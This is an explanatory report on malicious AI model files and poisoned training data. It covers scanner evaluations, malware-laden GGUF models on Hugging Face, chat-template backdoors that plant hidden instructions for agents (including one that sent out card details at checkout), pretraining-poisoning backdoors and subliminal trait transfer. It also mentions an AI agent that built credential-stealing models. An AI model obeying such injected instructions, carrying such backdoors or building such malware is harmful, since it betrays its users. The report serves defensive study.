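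PickleBall also stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 (79.8%) of the legitimate ones. Its advantage came entirely from the four libraries whose models the PyTorch loader had refused. PickleBall loaded 46 of their 95 models, including only 15 of the 51 from the newer YOLO library. Creating an allowlist took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it added a median of 1.75% to loading time. The researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

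Even a strict allowlist can fail if the loader has a bug. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader that let a malicious file corrupt memory and potentially run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed it.

### Working out what the instructions are for

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, examines how a pickle uses suspicious functions. It steps through the pickle's instructions and records risky imports and calls without running them. A filter then removes routine steps, which shortens the record by 89% on average. Finally, a language model assesses from the remaining record whether the instructions rebuild a model or do something malicious.

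In each of three runs on the 1,051 test models, DITTO caught all 92 malicious ones. It raised an average of seven false alarms per run, a rate of 0.7%. Without the filter, false alarms rose to 50. DITTO's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.966, compared with 0.776 for the best existing scanner. DITTO took 4.2 seconds per model, and the other scanners took about 0.2.

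These results depend on which language model DITTO uses, which is DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the standard version. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models when it used GPT-4.1-nano instead, but made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. An attacker might also try to mislead the language model with text inside the file. DITTO withstood one preliminary test of this, which is too little evidence to rely on.

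### Running the model under observation

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) presents RE-MOAT, a tool that monitors what a model does to the computer, whereas the tools described so far examine or restrict a pickle's instructions. RE-MOAT runs the model in a test environment and records its system calls, the requests through which a program opens files, contacts servers or starts other programs. It then compares these calls with a list of what the framework normally does at each stage of a model's use. Loading a local file, for example, does not normally involve contacting a remote server. The researchers derived the lists from about 1,600 models and checked each entry by hand. The method works for several file formats, including pickle.

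RE-MOAT caught all 31 attacks in a test of known and new vulnerabilities. Four attacks came from earlier research, and the researchers built or adapted the other 27, including four that exploited a previously undisclosed flaw. They then tested RE-MOAT on 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and a manual check confirmed that all were malicious. Nobody checked the rest, so the number of malicious files it missed is unknown. This test also covered only loading and left out 10,815 files that needed extra software. Malware that detects monitoring might behave normally until later, although the researchers know of no model that does this.

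| Defence | Test | Malicious models missed | Legitimate models flagged or refused | Time per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 (6.3%) | Not reported |
| PyTorch restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 (37.7%) | Not reported |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) | 0.42 milliseconds extra |
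| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.16 seconds |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 28.7% | 0.21 seconds |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.25 seconds |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 0.7% | 4.2 seconds |
| RE-MOAT | Digregorio and colleagues (2026) | 0 of 59 | 0 of 275 | 0.1 to 2.3 seconds of set-up, plus up to 3.2 seconds |

The percentages from Qin and colleagues cover only the models that each scanner could process. ModelScan processed 79.3% of the models, PickleScan 98.3%, Fickling 98.9% and DITTO 100%.

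Most of the malicious models in the table came from Hugging Face. Researchers built only two of the 84 in PickleBall's test and 11 of the 92 in DITTO's, which reuses nearly all of PickleBall's. But many of the collected models are demonstrations that do no damage. RE-MOAT tested its tool on 334 models from PickleBall's set and relabelled 21 malicious ones as harmless, mostly because they did little more than print a message. By the original labels, the tool missed 21 of 80 malicious models, or 26%. The relabelling makes sense for a tool meant to prevent damage, but the insurer's engineers would still want to know that a model file was running commands it didn't need.

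Even a low false alarm rate can also produce many false alarms when malicious files are rare. RE-MOAT found about one malicious file in every 3,400. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, a scan of the same collection would produce roughly 550 false alarms alongside the 23 real finds. The number of false alarms might be lower in practice, because Hugging Face had either failed to scan most of DITTO's legitimate test models or labelled them unsafe. A person could review 550 reports, but PickleScan's rate would produce more than 22,000.

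### Formats that hold only numbers

Developers can avoid malicious instructions by using a format that stores no instructions at all. Hugging Face released one such format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, type and size of each array of numbers, and the numbers follow. The loader only has to copy them into memory. Many leading models now use safetensors by default, according to *CryptoTensors* (2025). In April 2026 the project moved to the PyTorch Foundation, as Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced.

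Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. These repositories had 2.1 billion monthly downloads, but 1.7 billion were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the figures don't show which files people loaded. Qin and colleagues found pickle in only 9.3% of 10,023 equally popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two studies identified pickle files differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that new models use pickle less often while older pickle models stay in use.

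Developers still use pickle partly because it can store almost any Python object, whereas safetensors stores only arrays of numbers. They also know pickle from PyTorch, and converting existing models can cause compatibility problems. Even when a company releases a model in safetensors, people who fine-tune it sometimes upload a pickle file of their training settings alongside the new model. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) compared the formats on 11 models and found that safetensors was 1.24 to 1.87 times as fast to read, but pickle was 1.26 to 1.51 times as fast to write for checkpoints of about a gigabyte or more. A team that often saves large checkpoints but rarely reloads them therefore has a reason to keep pickle.

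### Risks after switching

A safetensors file doesn't include the program that uses the weights. If the insurer's software lacks that program, the engineers have to get it elsewhere, perhaps by switching on trust_remote_code. The weights themselves can also contain a backdoor, which a safe file format doesn't prevent.

Some formats are designed to store a complete model without pickle. Keras, another AI framework, and Skops, a library for sharing simpler models, describe the model's structure as text, which the loader turns back into working objects. Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws in how the two handle models, each of which let a malicious file run code. The developers have fixed all six. In one case, Keras silently ignored its "safe mode" setting when it loaded an older type of file. When the researchers reported this flaw, Google's security team replied that "models are code"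 and that it didn't consider safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary.

In a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when safe mode was on, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to eight. Fixes take time to reach users. After Keras 3.9 closed the first of the flaws, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most of the newer releases.

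## How many malicious and vulnerable models public repositories hold

On 26 November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. In April 2025 the security company Protect AI reported unsafe or suspicious contents in 51,700 models, after scanning fewer than half as many repositories. The counts differ mainly because the researcher counted models built to attack their users, while Protect AI counted any model that could run code.

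### The November 2026 scan

All five malicious models were GGUF files. GGUF is a popular format for running language models on a personal computer, and a single file holds the weights and the settings needed to use them. Companies that train models usually release only the full-size weights. Volunteers then make smaller GGUF versions by rounding the weights, so many people get a model from someone other than its developer.

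Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes two features of the GGUF format that the attackers used. The first is that the loader ignores any data after the last array of weights. A GGUF file starts with a header and tables that give the location of each array, and the loader reads only those locations. An attacker can therefore attach a whole program to the end of the file without affecting the model. The safetensors loader rejects files with leftover data like this.

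The other feature is the chat template, a program that runs before every reply and turns the conversation into the text the model reads. Normally it marks who said what, but it can also add text that never appears in the chat window, so anyone who edits the template can give the model secret instructions. Safetensors models also come with chat templates, in a separate file, so switching to that format doesn't remove this risk.

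An account called Mir2k published two of the five models, each with a Windows trojan stored after the weights. The models had ordinary templates when Mir2k uploaded them on 22 and 24 November. On 26 November Mir2k replaced the templates with ones that told the model to begin every reply with a command. If the user ran the command, it would unpack and start the trojan. The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted AI agents. Whenever a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

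The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,488 of them to one Mir2k model, 458 to the other and 482 to the three timdedid models together.

Five malicious repositories out of 3,273,389 scanned is about one in 655,000. However, most of the scanned repositories contain no GGUF files, so they could not have contained this kind of attack. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them were GGUF repositories. The rate among those is about one in 45,000.

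### What an altered template can do

Before these attacks, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested altered templates on 18 models from seven families. They asked each model factual questions with the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". When the phrase was present, the altered template inserted an instruction to give plausible but incorrect answers.

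Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template and the trigger were both present. When only one was present, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son, one model correctly answered the priesthood with the original template but answered medicine when the backdoor was active.

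In another test, the template told the models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. They did so in 90% of cases when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in a comment and 67% when it was encoded. Fogel and colleagues repeated their tests on three models, using four programs to run them, and got similar results.

Agents can do more damage because they act on the hidden instructions. In one experiment, researchers gave a web-browsing agent a model whose template reacted to a checkout page. In all four trials that reached the page, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded in 61%, 69% and 19% of cases with three different models. One defence against malicious instructions reduced the attack's success rate on a second set of tasks from 83%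 to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, where the automated scans raised no warning. They suggest comparing a model's template with the one its maker published. This takes little effort, but it also flags templates that many organisations have customised for good reasons. They counted only 3,130 distinct templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, so a repository could plausibly have people review every new one. A keyword scanner would be easier to fool, since an attacker can encode the trigger phrase or split up the suspicious steps.

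### Flagged models and malicious models

Most other counts cover files that can run code while they load, such as pickles. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models as of 1 April 2025. The company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. The flagged models make up 3.7% of repositories if each is a separate repository, or 1.2% of versions if each is a separate version. Flagged models had nearly seven issues each on average, so dividing the number of issues by the number of repositories would greatly overstate the rate.

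Protect AI treats any code execution as unsafe regardless of intent, since attackers can disguise harmful code as something ordinary. This makes sense for a company deciding what to allow on its servers, but the resulting count shows how many models need closer inspection and is a poor guide to how many attackers there are.

The security company JFrog (2025) examined the models that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of them to be false alarms. Another 28,000 models were labelled "suspicious", including widely used legitimate ones. JFrog stood to benefit from a high figure because it was promoting a scanner that it said avoided these mistakes, but the result is consistent with the high false alarm rates in the tests of pickle scanners.

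JFrog's figure of 4% can't be applied to Protect AI's total of 51,700 models to estimate how many were malicious, because JFrog's percentage covers only models labelled unsafe by pickle scanning, while Protect AI's total includes suspicious models and other file formats. JFrog also counts a model that only opens the Windows calculator as a real threat, because an attacker could easily substitute a harmful command. A researcher counting actual attacks would probably leave it out. In an earlier study of about 100 models that performed hidden actions, JFrog described only ten as "truly malicious" (l33tdawg, 2024).

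| Source | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Düzgün | 5 repositories with malicious GGUF files | 226,310 GGUF repositories | 1 in 45,000 |
| Digregorio and colleagues (2026) | 23 files that a manual check confirmed as malicious | 77,974 files in several formats | 1 in 3,400 |
| Protect AI, earlier scan | 3,354 models with functions that can run code | More than 400,000 models | About 1 in 120 |
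| Protect AI, April 2025 | 51,700 models with an unsafe or suspicious issue | 1.41 million repositories | 1 in 27 |

The highest rate in the table is about 1,700 times the lowest. File type explains part of the gap, because a pickle can run code when someone loads it, whereas the GGUF attacks needed a user or an agent to run a command. Much of the rest depends on whether a study required evidence of harm before counting a model. Timing also contributes to the gap, because Düzgün counted only models that were online on one day, after Hugging Face had removed others.

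The table also can't show whether the problem is growing. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the problem of malicious models on Hugging Face "has scaled", and Protect AI's rate rose between its two scans. But Protect AI had improved its scanner in the meantime, partly by adding four detection modules, so it would have found more even if nothing on the site had changed.

### How far flagged models spread

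A flagged model is a danger only if somebody uses it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines how often that happens, using 16,977 models that Protect AI's public database listed as vulnerable in January 2026. This is a third of the company's April 2025 total. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it may have left out models labelled merely suspicious.

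They searched public GitHub code for the exact name of each model. They then used Hugging Face tags to find models fine-tuned from the flagged ones, and searched the code of Spaces, which are applications hosted on Hugging Face that anyone can try in a browser.

| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 projects |
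| Projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 projects |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models with 22,963 downloads |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

For more than three-quarters of the flagged models, the search found no references in public GitHub code. The most referenced model was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. Excluding test models, the most referenced was a classifier that labels text as positive or negative, with 594 references in 449 projects. It had been downloaded more than 655,000 times, fine-tuned into 24 other models and used in 82 applications.

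Fine-tuning spread the problem less than might be expected. Only 43 of the flagged models' 419 descendants were flagged themselves, although many had probably not been scanned. Most of the classifier's 24 descendants had no scan results, and only four had switched to safetensors. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. This suggests that the problem usually enters when somebody saves or uploads the new model. Malicious instructions in a pickle don't normally survive fine-tuning, because the software loads the weights and later writes them to a new file, but the person doing the fine-tuning is still at risk when loading the original.

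Nguyen and colleagues also examined how developers load these models. They selected 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, leaving out tests, and traced what the code did with each model's name. Sometimes the code passed the name straight to a loading function, and sometimes it passed the name through a variable or helper function first. In other cases it first checked a condition, such as whether a copy of the model was already on the computer. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin.

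The researchers then looked for loading code that matched the specific weakness reported for each model. They found 554 cases and judged that 553 lacked the relevant protection. In 533 of these, the danger was code in a serialized file such as a pickle. About half used functions that the researchers classed as having no safeguard, and the rest left out an available safeguard or turned it off.

The 553 probably include some safe cases. The researchers count PyTorch loading code as unprotected if it doesn't mention the restricted loader, but newer versions of PyTorch use that loader by default. Whether the code is safe depends on the installed version, and the researchers didn't determine that. The study also relies on Protect AI's labels, which may be wrong for its most reused flagged model, YOLO11. Ultralytics, the developer of YOLO, published that model itself, and false alarms are common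 with YOLO models.

The study could also underestimate use of flagged models because it covers only public code and misses programs that assemble a model's name while running. It gives a reasonable picture of where flagged models are used, but it can't show how many people have run malicious code.

### Imitations of well-known models

Several attackers have tried to attract downloads by imitating a popular model. In one campaign that began in September 2026, attackers published fake versions of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads in total (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*). One fake, downloaded 28,412 times, contained a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software, and no model. The attack worked if the user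 had switched on trust_remote_code, the option that lets a model bring its own Python code.

In May 2026 somebody copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, including nearly all of its model card, and added a program that steals passwords from Windows computers. The copy reached Hugging Face's list of trending models and showed more than 200,000 downloads before the site removed it. The security company HiddenLayer at first described the number as "likely artificially inflated" in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), but dropped that remark in a later version without giving a lower estimate.

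Other imitations reached few people. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake downloaded 108 times in three days. On 24 November 2026, an AI agent directed by an unknown person published fake Llama and Mistral models designed to steal credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the agent tested its first model on itself and published its own passwords. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories in the agent's account that day, and JFrog, which discovered the campaign, found no victims. Only two of the 13 imitated a well-known model. Nine were tests and two were for storing stolen data, so the repository count overstates the number of models meant to deceive users.

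Attackers can also prepare fakes before a model is released. Mir2k had created 12 empty repositories named after expected models, such as "Qwen4-27B", according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

### Malicious add-ons for AI agents

Registries of add-ons for AI agents also host malware. Users of the agent OpenClaw can extend it with "skills", add-ons containing instructions and sometimes code, which they download from a site called ClawHub. *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills*, from Cyber Security News, reports that the security company Acronis identified 575 malicious skills from 13 accounts. The skills were disguised as useful tools but installed trojans, cryptocurrency miners and programs that steal passwords.

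Two accounts published 334 and 199 of the skills, or 93% of the total. The 575 skills are therefore better evidence of how quickly an attacker can upload malicious skills than of how many attackers there are. The total is also a count rather than a rate, so comparing it with the five models from the November scan doesn't show the relative risk to users. That risk depends on how many legitimate skills ClawHub offers and how often people install the malicious ones.

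### What repositories do about it

Hugging Face checks files for malware whenever somebody uploads a change and displays a warning if it finds any, according to its *Malware Scanning*. Hugging Face also shows results from Protect AI and JFrog. In *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, Carreira and Quintero announced continuous checks of more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories against VirusTotal's malware database. People who think Protect AI's database has mislabelled a model can dispute the finding, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*.

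Hugging Face also disables repositories after researchers report them, and had disabled all five from the November scan by 29 November. Disabling repositories works less well against a persistent attacker. After Hugging Face and the Chinese site ModelScope removed accounts linked to the fake Qwen2 models, 19 more repositories appeared within days. Removing a model from one site also leaves copies on other sites. KIberblick found that Ollama, another site for downloading models, still offered one of timdedid's models on 29 November, and confirmed by its hash that the file was identical to the malicious one.

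Hugging Face hasn't committed to checking chat templates. Fogel and colleagues reported their findings to the company and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, but neither had promised a fix by the time the researchers published them.

### What scans miss

Hugging Face's scanners missed the fake Qwen2 models because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and didn't identify what the Python code would do. The virus scan also covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick, which cites Hugging Face's documentation. One of the Mir2k models was based on a model with nine billion weights, which would take up about 4.5 GB even at half a byte per weight.

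A model file can also look harmless because the dangerous part is elsewhere. JFrog describes a model marked safe that, when loaded, downloaded a second, malicious model. A scanner that examines only the first file is unlikely to detect the threat.

Düzgün's scan avoided some of these problems by checking both the templates and the unread space in GGUF files. But it couldn't find models uploaded later, and Mir2k changed its templates on the day of the scan. A day earlier, Düzgün would have found the trojans but not the instructions for starting them. The scan also couldn't cover private repositories or other sites. Hugging Face therefore held at least five malicious models that day, and possibly many more if attackers used methods the scan didn't look for.

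### Why downloads are not victims

The headline of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. As with LiteLLM, the count includes repeated and automated downloads. An attacker can also inflate the count to make a model look popular.

The Mir2k models infected a computer only if the user ran the command in the model's reply on a Windows machine. Downloading or loading the models was not enough. People who downloaded the files before 26 November received the trojan without the template containing the instruction to display the command. The timdedid attack worked only if an agent followed the false instruction and had permission to run it. The number of infected computers is unknown and may be far below 2,428.

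The number of people affected could exceed 2,428, which Faisal calls an upper bound. The download count had risen to 2,807 by 28 November, and the copy on Ollama showed another 173 downloads on 29 November. A single download can also serve many employees of one company.

Evidence of actual use is more informative but much harder to get. In the fake Qwen2 campaign, Pluto Security saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining cryptocurrency for the attacker at the same time. The machines stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000.

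## Experiments on poisoned training data

Poisoned training documents are harder to count than malicious model files because they can look like ordinary text, so most evidence about them comes from controlled experiments.

### Web addresses that change hands

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the images themselves. Whoever controls an address can change what it delivers after the list is published. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name.

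Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60 a year by buying expired domains. COYO-700M, a similar list, took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release, expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images were already on sale for less than $1,000 in total.

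The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets to see whether people still downloaded the images. Over six months, they logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they never served any images. In an offline test, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on that copy. The attack made the model mistake a chosen picture for a chosen object in 60% of cases.

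Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers usually train on copies that it publishes twice a month. Wikipedia copies its articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article will be copied, and edit it just before. Even if a moderator soon reverses the edit, it stays in the published copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, though their estimate ignores obstacles such as bans on abusive accounts.

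After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes of their images. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download tool to check images against these hashes. Three datasets published later still had no hashes. The check reliably detects a replaced image, but it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would have discarded about 62% of the images still online.

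### The 250-document experiment

Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers could get poisoned data into a dataset. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tested how much poisoned data it takes to affect a language model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The smallest model therefore trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual number of tokens.

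The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained three models for each combination of settings, 72 in all. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it directly after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. Many other backdoors become visible only after fine-tuning has taught the model to follow instructions.

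The researchers tested each model by giving it the openings of 300 ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and measuring the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded. Models trained on 100 poisoned documents didn't reach this threshold. Models of every size reached it with 250, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but didn't need more poisoned documents.

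The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two smaller experiments. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights, to obey harmful requests followed by a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack's success.

### A fixed number is a shrinking share

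The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. A model with P weights trains on about 20P tokens, which gives

poisoned share = 420,000 / 20P = 21,000 / P.

Doubling the size of the model halves the share. It was 0.0035% for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

This is a problem for any defence that aims to keep poison below a fixed percentage. If a developer can guarantee that less than 0.001% of the training tokens are poisoned, the smallest model's training data could still contain about 70 poisoned documents, which is fewer than the 100 that failed. The largest model's could contain about 1,500, six times as many as the attack needed.

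Spot checks also become less useful as datasets grow. If documents average 1,000 tokens, an inspector who reads 10,000 random documents from the smallest model's data has about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. The chance falls to about 1% for the largest model. Filtering is still worthwhile, because if a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant 25,000 for 250 to get through.

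### Harmful behaviour and later training

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and later experiments suggest that more complicated ones need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make an agent with four billion weights secretly use a tool when it saw a trigger. The attack never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it worked often only from about 1,000. As in the 2025 experiment, adding clean data didn't protect the model. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour began to appear without the trigger, which limited how many the attacker could add.

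Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later stages of training that turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models on clean examples of good answers, on human preferences, and finally on practice tasks with rewards. The resulting agent, which operates a computer by typing commands, still had a backdoor that made it run a command chosen by the attacker.

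With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the backdoor survived every stage. A test prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. In the largest model, which had four billion weights, the backdoor worked on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request. It worked on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The natural trigger worked on 51.9% of prompts in a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% in one with 0.6 billion. The poisoned models scored within one percentage point of clean ones on general ability tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

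However, 0.1% of that dataset was 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish attack. In a single training run where Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts. The experiment also can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters, because all the models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

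Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning on clean instructions. The poison made models favour one company over a competitor, without any trigger. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. One possible reason for the difference from backdoor attacks is that clean training can correct a general preference but rarely includes a backdoor's trigger.

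Another exception is the attack in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which planted a favourable attitude towards a person, country or religion during fine-tuning. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered and clean data diluted their effect. Researchers also use the share to study general damage to a model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates it to how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text.

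| Study | Planted behaviour | Amount of poison and result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 100 documents failed; 250 worked at every model size |
| *SilentCall* | Secret use of a tool after a trigger | No success below 750 examples; common from about 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's command after a rare trigger | 2,500 documents worked on 1.4% of prompts; 500,000 worked on 10.5% |
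| Draganov and colleagues | Favouring a person, country or religion | Success depended on the poisoned share |

The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor estimate of how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a harmful backdoor. The broader finding, that adding clean data may not prevent poisoning from working, has held up for behaviours with a fixed trigger. However, these studies did not test it on models as large as today's leading ones.

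### From a web page to the training set

Most of these experiments put the poison straight into the dataset. A real attacker would also have to get it past the developer's crawler and filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely text posted in website comment sections would be to get through. They worked on saved copies of pages to avoid posting anything on real sites.

Researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. When they replaced existing comments with their own text, 71.9% of it survived the step that extracts plain text from a page. Only 5.5% of the resulting documents then passed the filters for length, repetition, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set. The researchers concluded that an attacker would have to target between 100,000 and one million pages to get 250 poisoned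 documents into the training set, which automated posting could make possible. Text in advertisements didn't get through because the crawler's plain text left it out.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In testing, this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims, so the attack that needed only 250 documents would probably fail against a developer who rewrites the data, but subtler poison might survive.

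### Traits hidden in generated data

Developers also train models on text generated by other models, which is often cheaper than paying people to write it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that such text can pass a trait from one model to another without mentioning it. A fuller account, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

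In the main experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything except numbers and basic punctuation, and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that had not been told it loved owls showed no comparable change.

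Harmful behaviour spread in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which was already known to make models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then had it generate numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. When the teacher wrote solutions to school maths problems instead, the figure was about 8%, even though the researchers had removed wrong answers and anything that looked harmful.

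Cloud and colleagues proved that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from unrelated data whenever the two start with the same weights. In the simplest case, the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights a small distance in direction d, which makes it name owls more often. Its outputs on any input then change by about Jd, where J describes how each output responds to each weight. One small training step moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this direction and d is |Jd|², which can't be negative, so the step either moves the student towards the teacher's trait or leaves it neutral, whatever the inputs are about. The proof covers only one small step, while real training involves many.

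The proof also suggests why unrelated models rarely passed traits to each other through numbers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did, but they reportedly started from the same weights.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning in openly available models comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights fixed. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. One student model named the wolf in up to 50% of its answers with the matching prompt but only about 13% without it. Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether this explains the results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

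Subliminal learning has been reproduced, but it doesn't occur in every model or for every trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found that one model, Ministral, didn't show it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new kinds of task, all using LoRA. In a summarising task, a preference for whales passed on almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did.

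### Why inspecting the text is not enough

Hidden traits can spread through ordinary text as well as through unusual training data such as number sequences. Draganov and colleagues asked a teacher model to answer everyday questions briefly while favouring, for example, the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the country, which left a dataset that appeared to teach only brevity. Student models from other model families still picked up the preference, so this attack didn't require the teacher and student to start from the same model.

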